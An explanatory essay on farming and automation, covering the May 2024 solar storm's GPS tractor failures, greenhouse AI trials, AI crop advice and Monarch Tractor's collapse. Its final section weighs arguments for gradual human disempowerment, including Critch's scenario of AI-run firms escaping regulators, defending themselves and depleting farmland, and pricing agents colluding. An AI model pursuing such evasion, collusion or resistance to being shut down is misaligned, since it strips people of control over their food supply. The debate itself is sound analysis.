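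Farmers who could steer by hand still had reasons to wait. Without section control, a planter drops expensive seed on ground it has already planted. Sprayers and harvesters later follow the lines stored at planting, and LandMark warned that getting them to follow rows planted during the storm would be difficult or impossible. Griffin and colleagues add that landowners have come to expect straight rows, so crooked ones can hurt a farmer competing to rent land. Rob Proulx, a precision farming specialist at North Dakota State University, advises farmers to park their planters until such a storm passes. But rain had already kept many farmers out of their fields for weeks, and crop insurance deadlines were approaching.

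### The estimate, from one farm to twelve states

Losing a few hours of planting in May can cost a farm money in the autumn, because corn planted late yields less. Suppose a farm plants 500 acres a week later than planned, and the yield falls from 98 to 94 percent of a possible 200 bushels an acre. The farm loses 8 bushels an acre, or 4,000 in all, worth $16,000 at $4 a bushel.

Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, and his colleagues used the same percentages for their estimate of the storm's cost. They began with a single Illinois farm that relies on satellite guidance, and first worked out how much land its planter covers:

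acres per hour = speed (mph) × width (feet) × field efficiency ÷ 8.25

Assuming a field efficiency of 70 percent, which allows for turning and refilling, a 12-row planter 30 feet wide covers 15.9 acres an hour at 6.25 miles per hour. A 16-row planter 40 feet wide covers 21.2 acres an hour at the same speed. A four-hour stop therefore leaves 64 to 85 acres unplanted, depending on the planter.

The next step was to estimate the yield lost on those acres. Corn planted in the week of the storm can reach 98 percent of the state's average of 203 bushels an acre. Corn planted one, two or three weeks later can reach 94, 84 or 74 percent. A three-week delay therefore reduces the yield by 49 bushels an acre, and the farm loses between $12,000 and $17,000. With a one-week delay, it loses about $2,100 to $2,800.

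Illinois has 71,123 farms, and about 34 percent of them use satellite guidance. Nobody knows how many of those relied on the kinds of correction that failed, so the study tries 25 percent as a low case and 75 percent as a high one. Repeating the calculation for twelve Midwestern states gives these totals:

| Farms affected | Planter | One-week delay | Two weeks | Three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
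| 39,580 (25%) | 12-row | $70 million | $247 million | $424 million |
| 39,580 (25%) | 16-row | $94 million | $329 million | $565 million |
| 118,735 (75%) | 12-row | $212 million | $742 million | $1,272 million |
| 118,735 (75%) | 16-row | $282 million | $988 million | $1,695 million |

The estimated loss ranges from 17.4 million bushels, worth $69.6 million, to 424 million bushels, worth $1.7 billion. Griffin and colleagues call the loss a negligible one or two bushels an acre when spread over all 90.6 million acres of American corn. That fits the low case with a three-week delay, but the full range is 0.2 to 4.7 bushels an acre. The top figure would be more than 2 percent of a 200-bushel yield.

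The top of the range is hard to believe. It implies that 118,735 farms each left 85 acres unplanted, or about 10 million acres in four hours. That is roughly 13 percent of the twelve states' corn land, about the same share as these states planted, on average, in that entire week. The calculation assumes that every affected farm had a fairly large planter, was planting corn when the signals failed, and then stopped completely. But some guidance users grow other crops, and others kept planting. The smallest case, 2.5 million acres, is about a quarter of the week's planting, which is still high but more plausible for a dry Friday after weeks of rain.

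If a farm has three weeks of planting left and no hours to spare, a four-hour stop moves every remaining field back by four hours. The effect on the harvest is about the same as planting the acres missed during the stop three weeks late. A farm that catches up sooner loses less. Patrick O'Connor finished his corn within the week, so by the study's method he lost nothing on that crop. Planting had caught up with its long-term average by 26 May, which suggests that a three-week delay was not typical.

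The estimated loss also depends on the yield penalty assumed for late planting. A University of Illinois estimate puts the penalty for a three-week delay at 10 percent of maximum yield instead of 24, which would reduce the Illinois farm's loss to between $5,200 and $6,900. That estimate leaves out the difficulty of harvesting late corn in time, which the higher figures include. farmdoc daily's *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?*, which Griffin wrote soon after the storm, cites an older whole-farm model in which losing half a day in late April cost $2,684, even with the delayed acres planted at the end of the season. The model used conditions from 2011.

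The study covers only corn and leaves out the value of records that planters failed to make during the storm. It also does not account for the higher price that farmers might receive for a smaller crop.

### Why headlines gave a single figure

The first widely reported estimate of the cost to American farms, $500 million, came nine months before the study. Castillo (2024), in *This spring's solar storm could cost American farms $500 million*, attributed it to Griffin and explained it as a loss of about $1 an acre. But the main field crops cover roughly 240 million acres, so a loss of $1 an acre would total about $240 million. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Last November's solar storm was serious enough to cause 'catastrophic issues'* still repeated the $500 million figure.

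The study gave journalists and press officers twelve totals to choose from. In April 2025, *Could last year's Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?* (Klaudt, 2025) gave $565 million, the total for the low number of farms with 16-row planters and a three-week delay. In June 2026, MPR News reported a billion dollars in its headline and more than that in its text. Only the two cases with the high number of farms and a three-week delay exceed a billion. Griffin's short version of the study in *SpaceWx Economics* may have encouraged such figures. Its text gives the whole range, but its only table of losses shows the high number of farms with the larger planter.

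The figure for the loss per farm changed in a similar way. NASA (2025) quotes Griffin as saying that affected farms lost about $17,000 on average, and MPR News applies the same average to the High Plains. The nearest figure in the study is $16,526, for an Illinois farm with the larger planter and the longest delay. That is the highest figure for any state, and the equivalent for Nebraska is $14,654. All these figures are possible under some assumptions, but none is a measurement of what farmers lost.

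### Farms that can't go back to manual work

In 2010 Griffin estimated that a season without satellite guidance would cost nearly $500 million, by assuming farms would lose the gains they had made by adopting it. A driver steering by eye overlaps each pass by about 10 percent, so a 40-foot implement does 36 feet of useful work. By this reasoning, a farm with a 16-row planter that normally plants 85 acres in four hours would plant about 8.5 fewer if the driver steered by eye, and none if the farm had to stop.

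Griffin and colleagues now argue that the older method no longer works. Farms have reorganised around guidance, so switching it off does not return them to their earlier efficiency and can "cripple a farming system". Nemec, for example, could plant by row markers before he had guidance, but on 10 May he had neither guidance nor markers. To go back, a farmer would need the old equipment, some practice in using it and a planter narrow enough for markers.

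John Holles, a Minnesota farmer, told Strip-Till Farmer that he used his markers while the signal was bad. His row shutoffs failed, he added, "but we didn't have them 20 years ago either." He went back to something like his earlier efficiency because he had kept his markers. Griffin and colleagues' argument is convincing for farms like his, but it doesn't apply to all farms that use guidance. They also write that the storm cost about as much as the 2010 estimate for a whole season, but that depends on which total for the storm is used, since the lowest is a seventh of the 2010 figure.

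Giving up the markers can still be a sensible choice. According to the study, storms of grade G4 or G5 struck during the spring planting months in only two years from 2000 to 2024. The first was 2005, when farmers used automatic steering on less than a fifth of planted acreage. If such a storm costs a farm $2,100 to $17,000 every twelve years or so, the average is about $175 to $1,400 a year. Markers for a very wide planter could cost more than they save. However, when many farms give up markers, a whole region loses its fallback, and neighbours can't help one another because their tractors depend on the same signals.

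Most farms adopted satellite guidance during the solar cycle that ran from roughly 2009 to 2019, which had no storms near the top of the scale. A farmer who bought it then could have used it for a decade without seeing it fail this way.

### A signal failure, not an AI error

The storm caused a signal failure, not an AI error. The steering controllers worked as their engineers intended but received wrong positions. Better software might have limited the trouble. A tractor can't jump ten feet sideways, so a controller could reject a position reading that shows such a jump. A slow drift would be harder to detect.

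Many farms lost guidance at once, but the effects were less tightly coupled than those of the robotaxi stoppages. A tractor stopped in a field blocks nobody, and a farm that loses an afternoon can often make it up within days. Rain that spring had already used up much of this spare time, so the timing of the failure mattered a great deal.

Having a farmer in the cab also helped, because Nemec and Hiser could see that their tractors were going wrong. But people can miss such errors. Another farmer told Strip-Till Farmer that the edge of his neighbour's field was off by four rows, or ten feet, and that he was surprised the neighbour had not caught it. A tractor with nobody on board would need another way to check its position, since the receiver's reading can look normal even when it is wrong. Wrong or missing planting maps can also cause errors in any program that later uses them, including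 AI that makes crop decisions.

### Warnings and backups since the storm

Before the storm arrived, NOAA issued its first severe storm watch in almost two decades. Its forecasters warned airlines and electricity companies but, according to MPR News, did not know how the storm would affect farmers. Many farmers therefore suspected their own machines. Nemec bought an upgrade to his satellite positioning before he learned what was wrong. In its first text message, at 5 p.m. on Friday, LandMark said only that it was seeing GPS problems across its area and looking for a solution.

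Griffin and colleagues doubt that earlier warnings would have saved much of the crop, because most farms were already planting as fast as they could. They think it would be more useful to tell farmers during a storm that it is disturbing signals, so that farmers don't waste time looking for a fault in the tractor. Farmers can already check this roughly on NOAA's website. In Klaudt's article, Griffin explains that green bars on the site's storm chart mean the problem is probably local, while several hours of dark red bars suggest that the Sun is the cause.

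Dealers have become quicker to warn their customers. In June 2025, LandMark Implement's *Geomagnetic Storm Message* told farmers about a moderate storm that NOAA had forecast. It also explained a setting, best switched on before the bad corrections begin, that lets a receiver run longer without new corrections from the base station. LandMark cautioned that a storm like the one in May 2024 could still spoil accuracy, and that the best course was to stop and wait. John Deere's *GPS & StarFire™ Status* page now includes a forecast of solar activity.

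Farmers also need to know how long an outage will last. Dobrijevic's *How the sun threatens your nuts* describes Griffin's proposal for short-term forecasts of outage length, based on a study of peanuts. Peanuts grow underground, and diggers that can't follow the planted rows precisely leave at least 11 percent of the crop in the soil. In Griffin's model, growers do better to wait for the signal early in the planting season and to carry on without it later. He estimates that accurate forecasts would be worth $33 million a year to peanut growers in the south-eastern states. The work was still under peer review when Dobrijevic reported it.

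Newer equipment offers partial protection. Trimble, which makes guidance systems, claims that its IonoGuard technology let RTK customers work through the May 2024 storm without major disruption, but the company has a commercial interest in saying so. Experts told MPR News that by June 2026 there had been no widespread upgrades to prevent a repeat.

Storms have continued to disrupt GPS signals since then. In October 2024, weaker storms interfered with automatic steering during the harvest. Dobrijevic reports in *Powerful solar storms are a nightmare for farmers* that one tractor's position was off by nearly a foot and that the tractor twice slipped a row to the side. Starr (2026), in *GPS Glitched Across The US by as Much as 33 Feet*, describes much larger errors during a storm in November 2025. These lasted for hours and stretched from coast to coast, but came outside the main farming season.

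A more independent fallback would steer without satellites. Developers are working on machines that steer with cameras and AI, and Griffin and colleagues suggest local radio beacons for fields of high-value crops. Cameras work less well in dust and darkness, but a solar storm would not make them fail along with the satellite signals.

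## AI in charge of growing: greenhouse trials, crop advice and a failed tractor maker

The solar storm of May 2024 misdirected tractors, but farmers still decided what to plant and how to look after their crops. Researchers have tested software that makes many of those decisions in greenhouses. In a 2018 trial, one of five AI-run compartments earned more from cucumbers than experienced growers did, while another fell behind after its plants went short of water for several days.

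### Cucumbers by remote control

*Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019) describes the first Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, held at Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands. Five teams each ran a 96-square-metre greenhouse compartment remotely, and Dutch growers ran a sixth for comparison. The crop was cucumber, planted as seedlings on 14 August 2018 and last harvested on 7 December.

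Greenhouse growers work largely by choosing setpoints, which are targets like the temperature on a thermostat. A computer on site runs the heating, vents and lamps to reach them. In the trial, the teams' algorithms chose the setpoints, including carbon dioxide levels and the time between waterings. The algorithms sent new setpoints and received measurements every five minutes. The growers had a similar computer and needed to adjust it only occasionally, so the trial compared two ways of choosing setpoints in greenhouses that were already highly automated.

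Net profit counted for 50% of each team's score, efficient use of energy, water and other inputs for 20%, and a jury's opinion of the algorithm for 30%. A top-grade cucumber was worth €0.30 to €0.40, depending on the week, and the teams learned the prices only during the season. Net profit excludes the cost of the greenhouse and its equipment, which was the same for every team. The listed costs also don't include developing the algorithms.

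A team called Sonoma won, with the largest harvest and the highest profit. It used as much artificial light as it could and kept raising the carbon dioxide level. Per kilogram of cucumbers, it needed less heat, water and carbon dioxide than anyone else, and an average amount of electricity. The growers used the least electricity and got the most fruit from each unit of light for almost the whole season. Their plants also shed the fewest young fruits, which plants drop when they can't feed them all. But the growers used little artificial light at first, to prepare the plants for autumn, and their early harvest was low.

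Sonoma's strategy paid off partly because electricity was cheap. Hemming and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that 1 percent more light gives 1 percent more yield. Suppose a square metre of cucumbers earns €40 over a season. Ten percent more light would earn another €4, so spending €3 on the electricity is worthwhile. If the price of electricity rises by 50 percent, the same light costs €4.50, more than it earns. An algorithm that assumes more light is profitable would keep losing money until someone changed the assumption or gave it the new price.

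Team deep_greens kept its compartment very warm, so its fruits were ready 13.4 days after flowering, compared with an average of 17.3. The team had a good harvest at first but used the most heat and electricity. In October the remote connection to its AI had problems and the plants got very little water for several days, after which the harvest dropped and never caught up.

The paper mentions the connection problems and the lack of water together but doesn't say whether one caused the other. The plants grew in slabs of rockwool, a mineral fibre that holds a much smaller reserve of water than a field does, so there was little time to fix a watering problem. A basic watering schedule on the local computer could take over whenever instructions stopped or watering fell below a safe minimum.

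The trial is good evidence that AI can grow a crop about as well as skilled people, but weak evidence that it does better. Each team had one compartment for one season, so a small difference could be chance. The growers cut off their plants' growing tips on 9 November, at least ten days before any of the teams, which may have reduced their late harvest. Simulations suggested that the growers would have earned more with Sonoma's lighting, plant spacing and pruning, which they could have adopted without AI.

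### The work that people kept

Sonoma's victory also relied heavily on human expertise. The team had built an algorithm that could keep learning as it ran, but the trial was too short for that, so the team used a strategy that experts had written by hand. In all five teams, people chose how densely to plant before the trial began, and in four, expert rules rather than the learning algorithm determined how to prune the plants. Greenhouse workers pruned the plants, picked the fruit, and counted and weighed it by hand.

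Disease also needed human attention. In November, small spots of fungus appeared in the compartment of a team called The Croperators, and the team was advised to make the air drier. It switched off the misting, opened the vents and turned up the heating pipes to keep the temperature steady, so its energy use rose steeply. The algorithms had little chance to learn about such problems beforehand, because real growing records were scarce and the simulated ones that the organisers gave the teams for training left out pests and diseases.

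Later challenges used other crops. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) describes the second, which again used six compartments. It adds that a pandemic can keep growers away from their crops, a reason for remote control that few people had considered in 2018. The fourth challenge used dwarf tomatoes. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (2025) describes autonomous control of climate and irrigation as "coming within reach of commercial practice" after working in experiments, a modest claim seven years after the cucumber trial. A commercial greenhouse of one hectare is about 100 times the size of a trial compartment, so several days without enough water would cost its owner far more than in a trial.

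### One adviser for thousands of farms

A greenhouse algorithm controls one building, while advice software can recommend to thousands of farms at once which crop to plant, how much fertiliser to use or when to spray. Farmers still decide, but those with no agronomist to ask may simply follow the recommendation.

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Asaf Tzachor and colleagues warned about the risks of relying on farm AI. In one of their scenarios, attackers corrupt the data that farm AI uses or shut down sprayers and robotic harvesters. In another, a system designed only to maximise this year's yield uses too much fertiliser and wears out the soil. They suggested that companies involve ecologists in design and hire friendly hackers to look for weaknesses.

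Yuan and Sun (2026), in *Identifying systemic risks and mitigation strategies of artificial intelligence in agriculture*, collect similar concerns from 125 papers. They sort the risks into social (such as lost jobs), technical (such as wrong or unexplained decisions and poor network security) and ecological (such as pollution and loss of biodiversity). They also warn that one kind of failure can lead to another, as when a model's error causes farmers to spray too much pesticide.

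Even without an error or attack, AI advice could lead farmers to grow fewer kinds of crops. *AI through the looking glass* (Ryan, de Roo and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical advice system trained mostly on records from large farms. Those farms tend to grow a single crop with synthetic fertiliser and pesticides, so the system learns to recommend that. A smallholder who grows several crops together gets advice based on a kind of farming they don't practise. If they follow it, their farm becomes more like the large ones, and the records used to train the next version become more uniform.

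Advice that would help any one farm can also hurt farms as a group if they all follow it. Suppose onions fetched a high price last year, and every onion grower in a region gets advice from a model to plant 20 percent more. A grower who did this alone would earn more. If they all do it and the extra onions push the price down by 40 percent, their combined earnings fall by 28 percent (1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72). To avoid this, the model would have to predict how many farmers will take its advice.

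The same applies to disease. If thousands of farms spray the same fungicide on the same advice, any strain of fungus that survives it can spread through all of them. Something similar happened without AI in 1970, when a leaf blight destroyed about 15 percent of the US corn crop because most of the hybrids farmers planted shared a trait that made them vulnerable.

Mistakes also take longer to show up in the field than in a greenhouse. A greenhouse cucumber is ready 11 to 24 days after it flowers, so a bad strategy shows within weeks, but a corn farmer may not learn until October that the advice from April was wrong. A farmer gets perhaps 40 harvests in a working life, too few to tell which of two good advisers is slightly better. Having so few harvests also makes experience valuable and slow to replace. Growers who follow software for ten years may lose the judgement they need to notice its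 mistakes, much as some corn farmers had given up the row markers they needed when satellite guidance failed.

These arguments are plausible, but they don't show that AI makes farming more uniform than it already is. Seed companies and government advisers have long given the same recommendations to whole regions. A model that uses each field's soil and weather could give more varied advice than a printed table of fertiliser rates, although a fault in the model could still affect all the farms that use it.

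There is little evidence of actual harm. Yuan and Sun searched for papers about risks and narrowed 16,710 results to the most relevant, so their review shows which harms researchers worry about, not how often those harms occur. Ryan and colleagues drew on four one-hour workshops with 32 professionals, only three of whom considered themselves AI experts. Neither study was designed to measure how often AI crop advice is wrong. The UNFI attack and the solar storm did real damage, but neither began with bad advice from an AI model.

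A useful field test would randomly assign some villages or farms to AI advice and others to their usual sources, then compare yields, costs and chemical use. It would need to run in several regions for several years, because even a thousand farms in one county share the same weather and pests, and a single season there may show only one of the ways a shared model can go wrong. For food security, the average gain would matter less than the results in the worst season and the share of farms that received bad advice that season.

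### Monarch's driverless tractor

Monarch Tractor, founded in California in 2018, sold an electric tractor, the MK-V, that was supposed to do farm work as well as give advice. The company advertised that it could operate "with or without a driver". The tractor cost roughly $90,000 to $100,000, was narrow enough to fit between rows of grapevines, and used cameras to navigate and record the state of the crop.

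Tom Gamble, a winegrower in Napa Valley, was an early customer of Monarch Tractor. Fortune (2025) reported that he was using the tractor's sensors to map his vineyard and planned to start using its self-driving feature that spring. In the company's *Gamble Estates Featured on KPIX*, he says that after two growing seasons the tractor was doing "more of what we expected it to do". Monarch chose which customers to feature, but he does seem to have been satisfied at that point.

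Other customers were less happy. Patrick O'Connor, a Californian winegrower (not the Minnesota corn farmer of the same name), said his tractor veered off straight paths and damaged his vines, and called it "actually quite dangerous" (Miami Herald, *This startup was supposed to revolutionize California's wine industry*). Ryan Carr, another winemaker, told VinePair that he never got his to work autonomously and that it was only really good for pulling a trailer at harvest (*Monarch Tractors Promised to Save American Wine With AI. Then, It Closed*).

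Three dealers sued Monarch in late 2025. Burks Tractor, in Idaho, had paid $773,008 for ten machines. It claimed that Monarch had described them as "fully autonomous and not limited by location or time", according to Farm Equipment. Burks also alleged that Monarch's sales team admitted, verbally and in writing, that the tractors could not drive themselves indoors, according to DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site. The other two dealers, both in Washington state, made similar complaints. Monarch's lawyers denied the claims in all three cases, then withdrew because the company would no longer pay them. The complaints are allegations by dealers with money at stake, not court findings.

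Praveen Penmetsa, Monarch's co-founder and chief executive, blamed the business model for the company's failure. He told AgFunderNews, in *Monarch Tractor CEO—‘We should have pivoted harder and faster’*, that investors had turned away from farm technology and that tariffs had made the hardware unprofitable. He insisted that the technology had worked, citing more than 500 machines and over 130,000 hours of use by customers. That comes to about 260 hours per machine, or less than 19 days of work at 14 hours a day, the running time Monarch claimed for a full battery. The total doesn't show how many hours were driverless.

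His best example is pushing feed towards cows on dairy farms, which he called a success for autonomy. That is hard to reconcile with the dealer's claim that the tractors could not drive themselves indoors, though barns differ and the software may have improved. Another co-founder, Carlo Mondavi, also weakened the defence by saying he had seen reliability problems on his own farm. He said he left after Penmetsa chose to fix them through software, while he wanted hardware changes.

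Penmetsa conceded that autonomy was harder to extend than he had expected, because "different farms have different operating domains", and each took a huge effort to automate. That helps explain why AI did better in the greenhouse trial, where the six compartments were identical, with the same equipment and crop variety, and workers were on hand. Vineyards differ in slope, row spacing and quality standards, and the tractor had to do several jobs in all of them. John Deere has taken a more gradual approach, adding autonomy to its existing tractors and selling them to large farms that grow corn, soy and wheat.

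### What the owners had left

Monarch lost its manufacturer in August 2025, when the electronics company Foxconn sold the Ohio factory where it built Monarch's tractors. In November Monarch warned 102 employees of layoffs and said it would license its software to other companies instead of making machines. Monarch had closed by April 2026. Patent records show that its technology went to the construction equipment maker Caterpillar, according to Thorpe's *Caterpillar Absorbs Tech Stack from Struggling Autonomy Startup Monarch Tractor*. Caterpillar sold its own farm tractor brand in 2002, so it may have little interest in supporting Monarch's former customers.

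Gamble told VinePair that his tractors depended on Monarch's cloud and stopped working when the company closed. He and his team had to crawl underneath one to unlock its wheels before getting it back to the shed, "where it sits rotting". He compared the shutdown to Waymo switching off all its systems and leaving its cars stranded in the streets.

Other owners' experiences suggest that the closure did not disable every tractor. O'Connor still used his in June 2026, though only as a battery and to cut wood with an attachment he had added. *MK V Tractor*, a user-editable page on the repair site iFixit, describes tractors sold at auction "in various degrees of operation (or not)". Silicon Valley Disposition (2026) advertised 110 new ones in January as fully operational, but it had an interest in selling them, and Monarch had not yet closed.

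Nothing in these accounts suggests that Monarch or Caterpillar deliberately switched the tractors off. The tractors could also stop working if they need authorization to start from a server that no longer responds. Monarch Tractor's *WingspanAI® Quick Start Guide* tells owners to set up operator codes through an online account, which makes this possible but doesn't establish that the tractor checks the codes online each time. A flat battery or a broken part could also explain some of the failures, and owners had trouble getting spare parts. To test whether the tractor depends on a server, an engineer could try to start a working MK-V without an internet connection and see which functions remain.

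Monarch's closure was costly for its tractors' owners but hardly affected the food supply, because only about 500 of the machines were in use. The closure of a company that supplied most of a region's tractors would have mattered much more. Retailers that lost Blue Yonder's software in 2024 could expect to get it back within weeks, but Monarch's customers can't expect a repair because no company is working on one any more.

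Some owners and enthusiasts are trying to keep the tractors running themselves. In iFixit's *Answers With Device "Monarch Tractor"* (2026), one person reports spending six months figuring out how the electronic controls work and asks others for service manuals. Before paying, a buyer of another driverless tractor could ask for its service manuals and a contract that releases the software if the maker closes. The buyer could also disconnect the tractor from the internet during the test drive to check that it can still plough, mow and return to the shed.

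## The argument that AI-run production could escape human control

Each failure described so far either ended or stayed small. Some AI safety researchers argue that people could also permanently lose the ability to decide what automated factories and farms produce, even while those factories and farms keep running. Nothing like this has happened, so the argument depends on its premises about competition, dependence and cooperation.

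### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, presented the argument as a story:

1. Competing technology companies sell "management assistant" software that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them.
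2. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.
3. The most automated firms close deals fastest and begin to trade mainly with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join robotic manufacturers in a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these firms. The workers leave with generous retirement packages.
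5. Banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies. Auditors lose the paper trail, and regulators can't work out how the firms make so much so cheaply.
6. People realise that the firms' aims threaten their survival. By then the firms' facilities are well defended and supply basic needs, so nobody can stop them.
7. The firms gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

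The law offers little help in this scenario because competition authorities judge firms largely by whether consumers benefit, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep the firms' business, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind.

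Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. In the story, competitive pressure to produce keeps the process on course, so shutting down one reckless firm would change little. The retellings make it plausible that the order of events doesn't matter much, but they can't show that the pressure would be strong enough, because every version assumes it.

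### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general theory of what people would lose. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately pressure them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because institutions need people. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Firms need workers, who spend their wages as customers. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output.

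Automation would directly weaken the dependence and much of the deliberate pressure that comes with it, since a strike achieves little if software can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get more of their income from oil than from taxes and so have less need to listen to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

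The argument describes two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. This could happen if AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy, or if markets stop maintaining the supply chains that feed people because other customers pay more.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that government efforts to correct the economy can shift the burden elsewhere. For example, if a government taxes AI-run firms and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

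### How interacting systems fail

Both accounts involve many AI systems dealing with one another. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the possible failures by what the systems want and whether people want them to cooperate. The examples here are invented:

- Miscoordination: systems with the same goal get in each other's way. Two delivery vehicles meet in a narrow street, both reverse to let the other through, and then both drive forward again.
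- Conflict: systems with different goals fail to cooperate. During a shortage, two grocers' buying agents each order far more than their shops need, in case the other does so first.
- Collusion: systems cooperate when they should compete. Rival hauliers' pricing agents learn to keep freight rates high although nobody told them to.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including private information, networks that spread errors, and feedback between systems that adapt to each other. The simulated ordering agents, whose differences grew from firm to firm, are a small example of the last two. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues still considered groups of advanced agents rare and mostly confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses.

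Any of these failures could empty shops or raise prices without ending human control. To reach a permanent loss, the argument needs four premises:

- Competition forces firms to delegate their decisions.
- Reversing the delegation becomes too costly.
- Owners and governments fail to agree on limits.
- The outcome occurs even if each AI system does what its owner wants.

### Does competition force firms to delegate?

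Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to become uncompetitive, because AI will make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains. That isn't yet true in general. Most American firms still don't use AI, and in the simulated vending business a conventional program earned more than four of the five language models did. But these results are better evidence about when firms might have to delegate than about whether they eventually will.

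Physical work could slow the process considerably. A firm can copy software in seconds, but it has to build each harvester and test it on real land. In the greenhouse trial, workers still pruned plants and picked cucumbers by hand, and Monarch's chief executive found that every farm took a huge effort to automate. Critch's story avoids this problem by assuming robots that can build almost anything. He responds to doubts about speed by saying that the same process can unfold quickly or slowly. But he accepts that a slow war gives people more chances to intervene than a fast one, and the same is probably true of a slow change in the economy.

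Customers might also restrain firms. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that people who still have money will decide what sells, even if AI makes most of it. A grocer whose software leaves the shelves empty will lose business. Kulveit replied online that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most culture can influence demand. Customers are also better at punishing firms for late deliveries than for a gradual loss of human influence. The firms in the production web are cheap and reliable for years, so people come to depend on them.

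The argument depends heavily on whether keeping people in charge slows a firm's growth every year or sets it back only once. Suppose two firms start out the same size, and the one with human review grows by 8 percent a year while its rival grows by 10 percent. The firm with human review makes up 37 percent of their combined size after 30 years and 14 percent after 100. If it instead loses a fifth of its size once and then grows as fast as its rival, its share stays at 44 percent.

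Davidson sees no reason for a large yearly cost, because an owner can let AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. If he is right, competition forces people to give up the work of running businesses but not their ownership. That is a serious gap in the argument, unless owners who stop supervising a business eventually lose the ability to take it back.

### Would turning back cost too much?

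In May 2024, some corn farmers lost hours or days because they had removed their row markers and could not return to manual planting. The production web requires a much deeper dependence, in which people cannot do without the machines long enough to replace them.

A simple calculation shows how the cost of stopping rises. Suppose human-run suppliers can increase their output by a quarter at short notice.

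| Share of a region's food from AI-run firms | Shortage if those firms stop |
|---|---|
| 20% | None |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 75% |

A government could easily stop the AI-run firms while they supply 20 percent of the region's food, but stopping them suddenly at 80 percent would be disastrous. Even then, the dependence need not be permanent. If human-run suppliers grew from the remaining 20 percent by a quarter every year, they could supply all of the region's food in between seven and eight years. The government could phase out the AI-run firms over that time, or put people in charge of the same warehouses and accept that they would run more slowly.

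The loss would be permanent only if something prevented this rebuilding. The skills or the land might be gone, or the firms might be able to resist. In one of Critch's versions, governments could shut the firms down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers a similar division plausible. Employees, suppliers and investors whose living depends on AI could form what he calls an "AI-loyalist" bloc and defend AI politically. Political resistance seems more likely than factories that defend themselves, since whole regions already campaign to keep a mine or a car plant open.

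The outages at Blue Yonder and UNFI were breakdowns, so they are weak evidence that people will permanently lose control of AI-run production. In a breakdown, deliveries stop, everyone notices, and people can repair the system, although some may go hungry first. After a permanent loss of control, deliveries might continue for years while people lack the power to change what the system does.

Breakdowns may even make a loss of human control less likely, by prompting restrictions. After visible failures, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways and Baidu's service in Wuhan shut for about three months. Both places had other ways to get around, so the restrictions caused fairly little disruption. Restricting driverless vehicles would be much harder in a city where they carried most of the food.

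### Would owners and governments fail to act together?

Davidson thinks people would probably manage to keep control. They will still own the capital by default, even if they no longer earn wages, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. He points out that a few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps dozens of people would need to agree. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of a disaster. He adds that the process is gradual, so people can respond later, when they will understand it better.

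He does accept that power could end up with very few people. If AI systems reliably do what people want, he guesses that a future in which everyone loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. His figure comes from notes he describes as very rough. Most people would have no say over their food supply whether everyone lost power or a small group of owners kept it, but those owners could still change course.

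Kulveit replies that people can keep a power in law after losing it in practice. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name. The king once had a large say in taxes and could spend the revenue, but he now has almost no control over either. A reader objected that English kings did not lose their power unnoticed, since Charles I lost a civil war and was executed. If so, history suggests that rulers usually see a loss of control coming and fight back, though they don't always win.

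Another of the paper's authors argues that leaders may fail to cooperate even when all would gain, because there is no obviously fair way to divide the gains. Some leaders might also knowingly accept AI taking over later in return for wealth and power now. Critch's competing regulators face the first problem, because every country might prefer strict rules everywhere, but each can attract more business by relaxing its own.

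Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues largely leave out resistance by ordinary people. Their account describes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and it treats society as passive. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

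His criticism is fair, but resistance may not be enough. As he says, the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and farmers went on to mechanise threshing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments with AI surveillance could stop protests before they grow. In Critch's story, workers who receive generous payments and very cheap goods have less reason to protest. National differences could help more, because a country that kept a human-run food system could supply others with seed, equipment and trained people.

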